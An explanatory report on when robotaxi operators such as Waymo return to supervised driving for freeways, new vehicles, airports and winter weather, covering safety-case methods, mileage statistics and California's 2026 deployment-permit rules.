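# When driverless car operators bring back human supervision for freeways, new vehicles, airports and winter weather

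## What does it mean for a driverless operator to go back to supervised driving?

A robotaxi is a hired car that drives itself. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened rides with nobody in the driver's seat to the public in Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, and has since taken them to other American cities. But when a robotaxi company adds a freeway, a new model of car, an airport or a city with snow, it often puts a trained person, called a safety driver, behind the wheel for a time, or lets only its own staff ride. Waymo calls its safety drivers autonomous specialists.

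By March 2022, for example, members of the public in the East Valley, a group of Phoenix suburbs, were already hailing Waymo cars with no driver. That month, Waymo announced in a blog post, *Taking our next step in the City by the Bay*, that it would expand to downtown Phoenix, starting with employees hailing trips and specialists behind the wheel. It also reported that staff in San Francisco had just started riding with the driver's seat empty.

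By the end of that summer, supervision varied even between trips that started in downtown Phoenix. On 30 August, as Queen Creek Sun Times reported, trips within downtown were driverless for employees and for Trusted Testers, the members of the public whom Waymo picked to try the service early. Trips from downtown to Sky Harbor Airport, a newer destination for the cars, were for employees and had a specialist in the driver's seat. The East Valley remained driverless and open to the public. Whether Waymo "is driverless" therefore depends on the place, the vehicle and the conditions.

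### What counts as a new domain

An automated driving system, or ADS, is the hardware and software that drive the car. Waymo calls its ADS the Waymo Driver. The definition in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, which sets out the state Department of Motor Vehicles' testing rules, covers systems that can perform the whole real-time task of driving, including steering, braking, watching for hazards and planning manoeuvres, "with or without a driver" in the seat. In supervised operation, the ADS drives while a specialist in the driver's seat watches and stands ready to take over. A car is driverless when that seat is empty, even if someone is sitting in the back.

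An automated driving system's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its makers designed it for. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, takes its definition from the engineering association SAE International. The limits it lists include geography, time of day, the environment, and the presence or absence of particular road features. A service that keeps to surface streets in fair weather has a different ODD from one that also drives on freeways and in snow, even if the cars are identical.

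That definition covers the conditions around a given system but not the vehicle that carries it. Moving the software to a vehicle with different brakes and sensor positions raises some of the same doubts as moving it to another kind of road, so a wider term is useful. A domain change is any addition to where, in what vehicle or in what conditions an operator drives. Downtown Phoenix was arguably two changes at once locally, a new area and a new vehicle. KTAR, a Phoenix broadcaster, noted that downtown riders would travel in a Jaguar I-PACE, whereas other riders had travelled in a van. The Jaguar was hardly new to Waymo, whose staff were already taking driverless rides in one in San Francisco.

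It is difficult to know how much of the old evidence carries over to a new domain. Waymo wrote in *Cities, freeways, airports* (2022) that driving in several domains had taught it which parts of its evaluation are fundamental everywhere and which depend on the context. It gave construction zones as an example of something any driver should be ready for, whether in a truck on an interstate or a passenger car downtown. It expected to work on other things, including snow and airport pick-ups, place by place. A supervised stage lets an operator look for what did not carry over while someone can still take the wheel.

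### The usual stages

An operator that follows the usual order takes a new domain through five stages.

| Stage | Who is in the car | Who can intervene | Who bears the physical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual driving and mapping | A human driver, sometimes a colleague | The driver, who has control throughout | The people in the car and others on the road, as with any car |
| Supervised operation | A specialist at the wheel, sometimes with riders | The specialist, at once | The specialist, any riders and others on the road |
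| Driverless, employees only | Staff and their guests, or nobody | The ADS itself; remote staff can advise it | Staff, guests and others on the road |
| Driverless, selected riders | Members of the public whom the company has admitted | The ADS itself; remote staff can advise it | Those riders and others on the road |
| Driverless, everyone | Anyone with the app | The ADS itself; remote staff can advise it | Any passenger and others on the road |

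The ability to intervene changes most when the specialist leaves the car. California's rules require a test driver to be able to take control at any time and perform the "fallback" immediately. The fallback, required when the system fails or the car leaves its ODD, is either for someone to continue driving or for the car to come to a stable stop. With no one in the driver's seat, the ADS has to make that stop by itself.

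Remote staff are a much weaker backstop than a safety driver in the car. Waymo explained in *Advice, not control* (2026) that its remote assistance workers do not continuously monitor the cars. They answer questions from the automated driving system, which may reject their advice. In February 2026 about 70 of them were on duty at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. The median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds to the American centres and 250 to those abroad, but a fast connection is of little use if the car misreads the road and never sends a question. According to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), only the company's US-based Event Response Team, which handles crashes and safety incidents, could move a vehicle, and only if it was stopped. Senator Markey's office, in a report on remote assistance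 at seven companies, argued that a car with no safety driver needs far more rigorous remote assistance safeguards than one with a human backup at the wheel.

The later stages mostly change who inside the car is exposed to risk. Limiting rides to employees keeps the paying public out of the cars while the company learns how they behave, and employees presumably understand the risks better than most people. It does little to protect a cyclist in the next lane, who encounters a car with no driver either way and whom no operator asks for consent at any stage. Financial responsibility and blame fall mainly on the company. California requires a company that tests, with or without a driver, to show that it could pay $5 million in judgments for injury, death or property damage. Under the state's new rules, the police can also cite the company for a moving violation when no human driver is present,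 as Rodriguez reported in *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026).

Waymo's expansion in the summer of 2026 mostly followed the standard order. On 8 July, Waymo (2026) announced that its cars in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa would soon drive without a specialist, first for employees and later for the public. Waymo had chosen Denver partly for its cold weather, and its preparations there dated back to the previous September. When the employee rides began, The Colorado Sun (2026) reported that the company had warned that September of a long period of testing with humans in the driver's seat.

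Waymo began admitting the public in September. *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026) said that the company would steadily admit people from sign-up lists of tens of thousands in each city. Las Vegas also opened to public riders that month, as KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas* reported. Denver therefore spent about two months at the employee stage, after most of a year of preparation. Dallas shows how long the remaining steps can take. In November 2025, *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) named Dallas among five cities where Waymo was taking the specialist out, a step the company now called "routine". Waymo waited until 4 August 2026 to let anyone in Dallas download the app and ride (Waymo, 2026).

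The five stages depend on two separate choices, whether somebody sits in the driver's seat and who may ride. Operators usually settle the seat first, but they don't have to. Phoenix New Times reported in 2022 that Trusted Testers, who are selected members of the public, would ride in downtown Phoenix with specialists as "backups" for the time being. Later that year, according to The Robot Report, Trusted Testers could ride to and from Sky Harbor airport at any hour with a specialist present. One city can also be at two stages at once. In December 2022, Waymo was able to drive across all of San Francisco with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2022). It carried selected members of the public in a large part of the city while employees and their guests continued pilot operations.

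### Three meanings of "return"

Those two choices are separate, so a headline about a robotaxi company "going back" to human drivers or to limited service can refer to quite different events.

Going back to supervised driving may mean a planned supervised stage for something new. In the same July 2026 post that announced steps towards driverless operation in four cities, Waymo said it had begun driving the Hyundai IONIQ 5 with a specialist present, to validate its technology for driverless use in that vehicle. This was a return to supervision only in a loose sense, because Waymo had never taken the driver out of the IONIQ 5. The company was putting a new vehicle through a stage it knew well, though a customer used to the driverless Jaguars might see a person at the wheel of the Hyundai and conclude that Waymo had lost confidence.

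When Waymo (2020) opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix on 8 October 2020, it said that all rides would be driverless only "in the near term". Later that year it would be "re-introducing rides with a trained vehicle operator", which would add capacity and let it serve a larger area. Claims Journal's *Waymo Opens Driverless Robo-Taxi Service to the Public in Phoenix* (2020) reported that driverless rides would be available within 50 square miles and that the relaunched service would cover 100, with attendants still aboard some of the vans. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Goes Truly Public In Phoenix* (2020) quoted the passage about bringing back operators, and the reporter admitted to being confused by it.

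Waymo planned to bring back human operators largely to cover areas its driverless service did not yet reach. Futurism's *Empty Seat* described a region of 100 square miles, only half of which allowed driverless rides. The pandemic was also a factor. Waymo had offered attended rides until March 2020, when it paused both attended and driverless rides because of COVID-19, a spokesperson told Futurism. It wanted to fit barriers between the front and back seats before operators shared a van with passengers again. "Re-introducing" was therefore accurate about the attended rides, but it did not mean that driverless cars had failed in the outer 50 square miles. Waymo also had a commercial reason, adding capacity, which had no obvious bearing on validation.

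It is unclear how far the plan got. When Tech Brew (2021) sent a reporter to Phoenix in late June 2021, Waymo One, the public service, was wholly driverless and still covered about 50 square miles, half the size of the company's testing zone. Waymo was not offering the larger attended service at that point.

Restricting rides to employees is a separate matter, because it does not put anyone behind the wheel. California's rules define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, who may summon it and enter a destination but does not monitor it. A Waymo engineer in the back seat can meet that definition. The employee-only rides in Denver limited public access, but Waymo's service there was moving away from supervision at the time.

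"Return" is the right word when an operator has carried passengers without a driver and then, after failures, puts drivers back on the same kind of road. Waymo did this in November 2026, when it stopped its driverless freeway rides for the second time that year after its cars had repeatedly entered construction zones. It told the Associated Press that it was "continuing freeway testing with trained autonomous specialists behind the wheel", a statement that also appeared in WFTV's *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways* (2026). Its driverless cars stayed on surface streets, where by Waymo's own count they were giving more than half a million rides a week, as Sataua reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026).

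## How does an operator judge whether a change needs supervised miles?

An operator can easily justify bringing specialists back when its driverless cars keep failing on one kind of road, as Waymo's did in freeway construction zones. The decision is harder before the operator adds a new road, vehicle or climate, because it has no failures to learn from yet. It has to work out what the change alters, decide how much of its existing evidence still applies, and choose tests for whatever that evidence doesn't cover. Supervised driving is one of those tests, but it is slow and expensive.

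Waymo has described its reasoning in three papers. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the company's tests and reviews. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) explains how Waymo constructs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the criteria for approving a release. Waymo staff wrote all three, so the papers are good evidence of the company's stated method but much weaker evidence of how strictly the company follows it.

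### What the change alters

Waymo puts every major change through a formal review that it calls a readiness determination. Webb and colleagues listed the triggers as a software upgrade, a major hardware change, a "significant expansion" of the ODD, or a new operating mode, such as removing the specialist. They did not define "significant". Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) repeated the commitment to give later changes, including a new vehicle platform, the same analysis as the original decision to go driverless. A review doesn't always lead to supervised miles, and the amount of new driving a change needs depends on what is different about it.

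An operator would naturally start with the hazards and how much harm they could cause. The engineering standards that Waymo cites define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, so a change that makes crashes rarer can still make driving riskier if it makes them more severe. A freeway has few pedestrians and no oncoming traffic in the lane, but a car travelling at 65 mph has nearly seven times the kinetic energy it would have at 25 mph. Webb and colleagues accept that approving a car for residential streets with 25 mph limits may take a different analysis from approving it for a mix of speeds.

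A car covers about 95 feet a second at 65 mph, compared with about 37 at 25 mph. Webb and colleagues explain that highway driving therefore also requires a longer forward sensing range, and that Waymo checks its hardware against the requirements of each intended ODD. A new vehicle needs the same check even on familiar streets.

The operator also has to consider the fallback, which is what the car does when something fails. A human driver can still push hard on a failing brake, but an empty car has nobody to do that, so Waymo specifies duplicate braking and steering actuators. Depending on the fault and the traffic, the car may continue to a better place to stop, pull off the road or stop where it is. Stopping in the lane might be tolerable on a quiet side street, but on a freeway it could cause a crash.

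The people and rules around the car may change too. A new city has different emergency services, and an airport has its own rules about where to stop. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, proposed that a safety case should name the routes or area of a deployment, since a generic description could fit many places. Some of the work, such as finding hazardous stretches of a route or studying the effect on traffic flow, makes sense only for a particular location. For a freeway expansion, Waymo also reviews whether its operations and incident teams are ready to support the cars.

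### Which evidence still applies

Engineers use change impact analysis to decide which safety work to redo after a change and which to reuse. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software-engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes one way to do this. Engineers link each safety requirement to the environmental features it depends on. When they add or alter a feature, an algorithm identifies the linked requirements that need attention, and the rest can stay as they are.

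The method also groups features under abstract headings such as "humans at risk", so that engineers can compare different environments. For example, a company taking a warehouse vehicle onto public roads could base its requirements for pedestrians on those it already has for warehouse workers. Fraunhofer says it found no established methods for documenting an ODD in a form suited to this work, but it sells consulting on the subject and so has some interest in finding a gap. The sorting probably depends a good deal on engineers' judgement.

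Waymo's approach ties a safety case to the vehicle configuration, the operational configuration, the operational design domain (ODD) and the intended scale. Favarò and colleagues, in 2023, described checking each piece of evidence for confidence, meaning how rigorously it was produced, and for coverage, which includes whether it represents the intended use. A change of domain mostly puts coverage in doubt. If a company adds freeways, its city-street miles are as well recorded as before, but they include few high-speed merges.

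If an operator adds freeways to a car it already runs driverless, its work on computer redundancy and cybersecurity should largely carry over. Its record of yielding to pedestrians will be of limited help, and it will need new evidence on merging, debris and stopping at speed. If it instead puts the same software in a new vehicle on the same streets, much of what it knows about how cyclists behave there still applies, but it needs to repeat its tests of braking, steering and sensing. The evidence about cyclists also becomes a little less reliable, because the software's decisions depend on what the new sensors detect.

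The 2025 guidelines allow this kind of reuse. Favarò and colleagues wrote that Waymo combines tests of the new configuration with data from earlier approved configurations that "remain behaviorally relevant and in scope". They did not give a rule for deciding which data are relevant.

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products that operate without human supervision, similarly leaves the choice of tests to the developer. Underwriters Laboratories developed it with Edge Case Research, a safety company. According to UL Solutions' *UL 4600 Edition 3 Updates Incorporate Autonomous Trucking* (2023), the standard sets no fixed number of road miles. The developer has to argue that its combination of analysis, simulation, closed-course testing and safe road testing is good enough, both for the initial vehicle and for each software update. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Vehicle Technology*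 adds that this argument, called the safety case, continues throughout the system's life. Edge Case Research (2020) described feedback after deployment as essential, including indicators of whether the safety case's assumptions hold. For instance, an operator that assumed its cars would recognise lane closures would have to revisit its argument if they didn't.

### What each kind of test can show

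Closed courses are useful for testing events too dangerous or too rare to wait for. Before its freeway launch in November 2025, Waymo staged an overturned car and a motorcyclist riding between lanes, as Government Technology's *Waymo Expands Robotaxis to Bay Area Interstates, Airports* reported. It also tested the failure of one of the car's two computer systems, and the backup took the car to an exit. Engineers can use tests like these to answer fairly definite questions about hardware and physics, but they can't learn much from them about a hazard that nobody thought to stage.

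Simulation provides far more variety. Engineers can take a recorded event, change the speed of another car or the timing of a lane change, and run it again thousands of times. By 2020 Waymo was simulating millions of miles of driverless operation a day. But engineers have to check the simulator against reality. To make a simulated car brake like a real one, for example, they need measurements of real braking, which Webb and colleagues describe collecting on closed courses. Simulation is therefore least reliable in the newest domains, where the company has the fewest recordings and measurements. A simulator that Waymo had checked only on dry roads would be poor at predicting how a car behaves on ice.

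On supervised miles, the actual software drives in real traffic, where other drivers do things that no engineer wrote into a scenario. Webb and colleagues say road testing has revealed previously unknown risks and supplied new scenarios for the simulator. But the specialist's presence makes some results less informative. If a car gets stuck, the specialist can drive it away, so the company learns less about how long an empty car would have blocked the road.

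Employee-only riding tests how the service works with no one in the driver's seat. If a car gets stuck and remote advice doesn't help, someone has to go out and fetch it. The dispatchers, roadside crews and support staff all have to do the jobs they would do in a public service. This stage is a poor way to discover severe hazards, since no one in the car can prevent the harm. It works better as a check on a system the company already has good reason to trust.

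An operator therefore has the strongest case for supervised miles when a change puts its cars in traffic that the operator can't simulate with confidence and where mistakes could do serious harm. Freeways and snow seem to meet both conditions, but changes to the app or the computer's cooling don't. A new vehicle falls in between because bench and closed-course tests can resolve many questions about its hardware but not how well the whole system handles real traffic.

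### Replaying a takeover

When a specialist takes the wheel, the operator can't tell from that alone whether the car was about to hit something or slow down by itself. Waymo uses counterfactual simulation to estimate what would have happened if the specialist had done nothing.

If a truck drifts towards a supervised car and the specialist brakes, engineers take the car's recording up to the takeover and have a simulated ADS drive on from there. They also simulate the truck driver's response, because a real driver might have reacted to a car that did not brake. Webb and colleagues write that Waymo uses both a single predicted response and a model with a range of possible ones. If the vehicles collide in the simulation, engineers estimate how severe the crash would have been. The results contribute to a predicted collision rate, which Waymo compares with a benchmark for human drivers.

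This is a better measure than a raw count of takeovers, because one takeover by a calm specialist might prevent a fatal crash while twenty by a nervous one prevent none. Nearly all of the record is also real driving, since Waymo simulates only what follows each takeover. Webb and colleagues claim "very high credibility" for the method for that reason.

But whether a crash occurred depends on the few simulated seconds, which rest on assumptions about how other people behave. Webb and colleagues acknowledge a fair amount of uncertainty about how humans would have reacted, and more for pedestrians and cyclists. A change of domain makes this worse. If Waymo bases its model of other drivers on city traffic, it may be wrong about how quickly someone brakes on an icy road or changes lanes on a freeway.

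### How much clean miles prove

Suppose a supervised test covers n miles without a failure. If the chance of a failure in each mile is p, and the miles are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p. When p is small, the answer is very close to −ln(0.05)/n, which is 2.996/n, or roughly 3/n. If the true failure rate were higher than that, n miles without a failure would happen less than one time in twenty.

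For 25,000 clean miles, the bound is 3/25,000, or about one failure in 8,300 miles. Lowering it to one failure in a million miles takes about 3 million clean miles. The last column below shows how often a system with a true failure rate of one per 100,000 miles would complete each test without a failure.

| Clean miles | Failure rates the test rules out (95%) | Chance that a system failing once per 100,000 miles has a clean run |
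|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | Above 1 in 8,300 miles | 78% |
| 100,000 | Above 1 in 33,000 miles | 37% |
| 300,000 | Above 1 in 100,000 miles | 5% |
| 3 million | Above 1 in 1 million miles | Practically zero |

A test of 25,000 miles can show that a system is plainly unready, but it can't distinguish a good system from an excellent one. If one failure occurs in n miles, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to 4.7/n, so showing that the rate is no higher than one per million miles takes about 4.7 million miles instead of 3 million.

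The calculation also makes generous assumptions. It treats the failure rate as constant, though rain or a software update could change it partway through. It assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the public will travel, and that somebody recognises every failure. It also treats each mile as independent, which is doubtful. A fleet that drives the same 25-mile stretch of freeway a thousand times records 25,000 miles, but on every trip it passes the same ramps and signs.

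For some hazards, the number of encounters matters more than the number of miles. If a car meets a lane closure once every 500 miles, it will meet about 50 in 25,000 miles. Even if it handles all 50 correctly, its true failure rate could still be as high as around 6%, or one closure in 17. An operator worried about a particular hazard would do better to seek it out than to add ordinary miles.

Severe crashes are even harder to assess because they are rare. Roughly one person dies on US roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a company would need about 300 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse. Webb and colleagues cite an estimate by RAND, a research organisation, that demonstrating safety through driving alone would take hundreds of millions of miles and perhaps billions.

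Waymo had covered only 74,000 driverless miles by the end of September 2020, days before it opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix. Even with no failures, those miles would have ruled out only failure rates above about one in 25,000 miles. The decision to open the service must have rested mainly on other evidence, including simulation and the rest of the 20 million miles the system had driven, nearly all of them with a trained operator aboard. This approach is reasonable and probably the only practical one, but it means an operator's confidence in a new domain depends heavily on how much of the older evidence applies there.

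### Inattentive supervisors and unusual riders

One objection to supervised testing is that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely requires them to intervene. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1948, people watched a dial for rare jumps of its pointer and missed more of them after the first half hour. In March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the operator behind the wheel had been looking at her phone.

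Webb and colleagues recall that early tests of systems that depended on human intervention convinced Waymo to build one that didn't. They also mention a fatigue management programme for vehicle operators but give no figures on how well it works.

The company replies, more convincingly, that it doesn't rely only on specialists to notice mistakes. It can run new software against old recordings from start to finish, including stretches where nobody touched the wheel. That helps it measure failures, but it doesn't protect a cyclist if the specialist looks up too late. The operator can still miss failures, too, which weakens what it can conclude from its mileage. If it recognises only half of the failures in its supervised driving, 25,000 apparently clean miles rule out only failure rates above about one in 4,200 miles. The objection also grows stronger as the technology improves, because longer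 gaps between takeovers give specialists more reason to relax. On the evidence, supervision is a useful safeguard in the early miles of a new domain but less dependable after weeks of uneventful freeway driving.

Another complaint is that employees are unrepresentative passengers. They know how the service works, they may be more forgiving of a strange detour, and many will have a professional interest in its success. A tired family with luggage might behave quite differently. This seems likely, but neither the 2020 paper nor the 2025 guidelines compare staff with public riders, so there is little evidence on how much it matters.

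Testing with staff instead of ordinary riders shouldn't matter much for most road hazards. Other drivers don't behave differently because of who is in the back of the robotaxi, so staff trips can show whether the car merges safely. The difference matters more for boarding, seat belts, misuse of the car and calls for help, but an operator can study ordinary riders with someone in the driver's seat. In early 2020, Waymo's public service in Arizona was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, of which only 5 to 10%, or roughly 50 to 200, were driverless. The rest let the company observe paying customers under supervision.

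### Who approves the change, and against what standard

Waymo's test is the "absence of unreasonable risk", a phrase from automotive safety standards that allows for some unavoidable risk. Favarò and colleagues broke this test down into twelve acceptance criteria in their 2025 paper.

| Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|
| System safety | Hazards from faults, design gaps and foreseeable misuse, and whether engineers have reduced those above the risk target |
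| Cybersecurity | How easily an attacker could exploit a weakness, and the harm that could follow |
| Verification and validation | Whether each safety requirement has passed its tests, and the risk from any that haven't |
| Collision avoidance testing | Crashes and likely injuries in conflicts that other road users start, against a model of human behaviour |
| Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles at each level of severity, against a human benchmark |
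| Impeded progress | Rates of improper stops, slowing and stranded cars, including near high-speed routes |
| Rules of the road | Scores in test scenarios and predicted compliance in traffic |
| Vulnerable road users | Overall performance near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| High-severity assessment | Performance in situations that could cause serious injury, and how often new ones turn up |
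| Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible result of each software bug, and whether engineers have dealt with it |
| Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", and whether teams resolve them on time |
| Field safety | Monitoring for new hazards in service, with the power to suspend some or all of it |

The human model in the collision avoidance tests represents an unimpaired driver who is watching the conflict, a higher standard than the average motorist. Several of the other criteria concern process, such as whether engineers have finished an analysis. No criterion automatically outranks the rest. Favarò and colleagues say that a single failing indicator rarely decides the outcome, although single events have blocked a whole deployment and restricted an active one. A substantial change of vehicle or sensors may also prompt an extra review.

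At Waymo, each method has an owner, who recommends targets and reports on how the release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews those reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board, which Webb and colleagues describe as executives from the safety, engineering and product teams, approves the targets before the evaluation and the release after it. A separate team writes the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. Setting the targets in advance is a sensible protection against changing them to suit a disappointing result. However, all of these people work for Waymo, which has a commercial interest in expansion.

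The Safety Board can also approve a release with limits. For example, it can exclude denser fog, release the software to part of the fleet at a time, cap the fleet's miles, or allow fewer of those miles in a city where heavy rain is more likely. An operator unsure about a new condition can therefore keep its driverless cars out of that condition instead of running supervised tests. This works well for freeways, which cars can route around, but less well for weather that arrives mid-trip.

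Outsiders can't see the thresholds Waymo uses. Favarò and colleagues left the targets and numerical benchmarks out of the 2025 guidelines, and the criterion on severe hazards gives its frequency threshold as "X%". They argue that the industry and regulators need to agree on what to measure before they agree on minimum scores, and they refer readers to other papers for how Waymo sets some of its targets. Webb and colleagues had earlier described the scenarios and metrics for collision avoidance testing as proprietary. Neither paper gives a supervised mileage requirement for adding a freeway, a vehicle, an airport or snow.

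Publishing a single mileage figure for all changes would make little sense, because 25,000 miles could be excessive for a minor change and far too few for a major one. Waymo could still publish its target and result for a particular expansion, so that others could judge whether the target was reasonable. California publishes the minimum test mileages it requires for a permit, but meeting them does not by itself show that a company's cars are ready.

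## Which changes does the law treat as new?

Waymo decides for itself whether an expansion is "significant" enough to need a fresh safety review. Under rules that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted on 28 April 2026, however, a company that already runs a driverless service needs the department's approval before it makes any of seven kinds of change. Section 228.12(b) of the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lists these changes.

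The department issues three permits. A drivered testing permit covers tests with a trained driver in the driver's seat, and a driverless testing permit covers tests with that seat empty. A deployment permit lets a company operate outside a testing programme, and it needs one before it can charge for driverless rides. Under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, members of the public may ride in a test vehicle only if they pay nothing and the company receives no compensation.

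### The seven changes

| Change to a deployment permit | Example |
|---|---|
| A different level of automation | Moving from a car that may ask a person to take over (Level 3) to one that can manage without a person (Level 4) |
| A new type of road | Adding freeways to a service on surface streets |
| A top speed more than 15 mph higher | Going from 45 to 65 mph |
| A new geographic area | Adding a county |
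| Removing a restricted condition | Driving in fog that the company had ruled out |
| A new make or model | Adding the Ojai, Waymo's electric minivan, to a fleet of Jaguars |
| Different days or hours | Starting an overnight service |

This list covers freeways, new vehicles and snow, but it has no separate entry for airports. An airport could count as a new area, though its owner also decides who may pick up passengers there.

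The speed entry covers only increases of more than 15 mph, so a company with a permit for 50 mph could go up to 65 without an amendment, even though a car at 65 has 69% more kinetic energy. It would need an amendment to go any faster, because the DMV measures each increase from the speed on the approved permit. If the faster driving were on a kind of road the company had never used, it would still need approval for that kind of road.

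The weather entry depends on which conditions the company has declared its cars can't drive in reliably. Applicants must list these conditions and need approval to remove one. The marked-up draft that California DMV published in April 2025 gives snow, fog, black ice, wet road surfaces and construction zones as examples. The final version uses broader terms, such as inclement weather, traffic and roadway characteristics. It no longer gives construction zones as an example, but a company whose cars can't handle them must still declare that.

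The testing and deployment rules also differ slightly. A company needs approval to remove or modify a restriction for driverless testing, but the deployment list mentions only removing one. Suppose a company had ruled out driving in any fog and now wanted to rule out only dense fog. It would clearly need approval to test that change without a driver, but it is less clear that it would need approval to make the same change in its service to the public.

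The list does not include new software, new sensors on an approved model, or a larger fleet. Waymo's stated policy is broader than the law in this respect, because software upgrades and major hardware changes trigger a review. The DMV had proposed an eighth entry but dropped it after comments. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the entry could have delayed changes such as a quick software update that helps emergency crews switch off the automated driving system.

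Adding an hour of service on Sundays needs an amendment, but a software update doesn't, even though an update can change how a car behaves around traffic cones far more than the extra hour does. Leaving out software is understandable, because a company that had to seek approval for every update might put off useful fixes. The DMV can still suspend a permit immediately if a company deploys autonomous functions that it didn't disclose.

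### What an amendment requires

The company pays $3,275 and describes its updated safety case. The description must cover equipment faults, hazards that can arise when everything works as designed, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and daily operations, and the company must support it with data from road tests or simulation. The California DMV asks for a description of the evidence instead of all of it, which the agency said could be highly technical and voluminous. The DMV may consult outside experts and ask for more evidence.

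The company must also have driven at least 25,000 autonomous miles on public roads "throughout the intended operational design domain". The minimum for a first deployment permit is 50,000. Low-speed vehicles, which can't exceed 25 mph, need 10,000 in either case.

For a large operator, 25,000 miles is a modest test. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would finish it in 25 days. Even driving that far without a failure would provide little evidence about how often rare failures occur, and the rules set no maximum number of failures.

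The minimum is also the same, 25,000 miles, for changes as different as adding freeways and extending hours. A company has to drive throughout the intended ODD, but the rules don't say how many of the miles must be in the new part. A company adding one county to a large service area could presumably do much of the driving in places it already served.

The DMV can deal with these gaps case by case. It approves an application only if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk, so 25,000 miles may not be enough. How well this works depends on how closely the department's staff examine each application.

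Companies with a drivered testing permit must also report each month the times a test driver took over because a malfunction kept the system from driving reliably. They used to report every "disengagement", which included any time somebody switched the system off, even as a precaution. The industry argued that many disengagements were routine, and the DMV agreed.

The new measure is probably better for comparing companies, since a cautious test driver no longer makes a system look worse. The California DMV also requires companies to report these failures even if a simulated replay of the takeover, such as Waymo's, ends harmlessly. However, the department may learn less about takeovers in which a specialist acted early, before anything had clearly malfunctioned, and these could be especially informative on an unfamiliar road.

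Heavy trucks face much higher minimums. A first permit requires 500,000 miles with a test driver and another 500,000 without one, and an amendment requires 250,000. At least 50,000 of the miles for an amendment must be driverless miles in California. Up to 200,000 can come from other states if the conditions there are the same or comparable, which the California DMV defines as similar in such things as road type, speed, climate and signs.

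The clause for cars makes no allowance for miles driven elsewhere, so Waymo's freeway driving in Phoenix presumably wouldn't count towards the 25,000 miles, though it might strengthen the company's safety case in California.

The DMV has 30 business days to tell a company that its application is incomplete. Once the application is complete, the DMV has another 30 business days to ask for corrections. It has no deadline for a final decision, though an unapproved application can expire a year after the company first submits it. For vehicles that need no driver, the DMV must also give public notice and wait 30 days before approving an application. The company must tell local authorities where and when the cars will run, but the rules don't give those authorities a veto.

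### When a test driver has to come first

A company can drive the 25,000 miles for an amendment under either testing permit, so this clause doesn't require anyone in the driver's seat. Whether a company needs a test driver depends on what its driverless testing permit already covers.

If that permit already covers the new road, vehicle or area, the company can do all of the driving with no one in the driver's seat. If it doesn't, the company must modify the permit before testing that change without a driver. Almost the same seven changes require a modification, and for any of them the company must first drive 25,000 miles with a test driver. In explaining the equivalent clause for trucks, the California DMV wrote that a manufacturer "must first demonstrate testing with a safety driver".

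So a company whose driverless testing permit doesn't cover freeways has two ways to add them to its public service:

- It can drive 25,000 miles with specialists and apply directly to amend its deployment permit.
- It can use those miles to extend its driverless testing permit, drive another 25,000 with the seat empty and then apply. That comes to 50,000 miles.

The first way is quicker, but the mileage rules would allow a company using it to go straight from supervised freeway tests to driverless public service, without ever testing an empty car on a freeway. The DMV could refuse to accept this. Waymo's usual practice of starting with employee rides would also prevent it, but the amendment clause doesn't require those rides.

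New entrants don't have this shortcut. A company seeking its first permit for driverless cars must drive 50,000 miles with a test driver to qualify for driverless testing, and 50,000 more without one to qualify for deployment. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the DMV's announcement of the rules, describes this sequence, which applies to first applications but not to every amendment.

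Some of these rules predate 2026. California already barred companies from deploying a change before the DMV approved it, and the DMV said it had left this ban out of its draft by mistake. The mileage minimums appear to be new. In its April 2025 draft, the DMV renumbered an existing clause from first to third, apparently to make room for them. If the minimums are new, Waymo did not have to meet a fixed mileage for the expansions that California approved before then.

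### Taking a road or a driverless seat away

Section 228.22 lets the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. The department can reduce the number of cars, cut the hours, or remove an area, a type of road or a kind of weather from the permit. It can also require a test driver or support staff in the car. A company with a problem on freeways could therefore lose permission to use them but keep operating on city streets.

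The California DMV normally gives 30 days' written notice. It can act at once if it finds an "imminent hazard", which it defines as a substantial likelihood of severe injury before an investigation could finish. The company can ask for a hearing, which the DMV must hold within 21 days of the request, but an immediate restriction stays in force in the meantime.

The DMV may also immediately suspend deployment of vehicles under an open federal recall that concerns the automated driving system. The suspension lasts until the company has dealt with the problem, and it can't extend to vehicles the recall doesn't cover.

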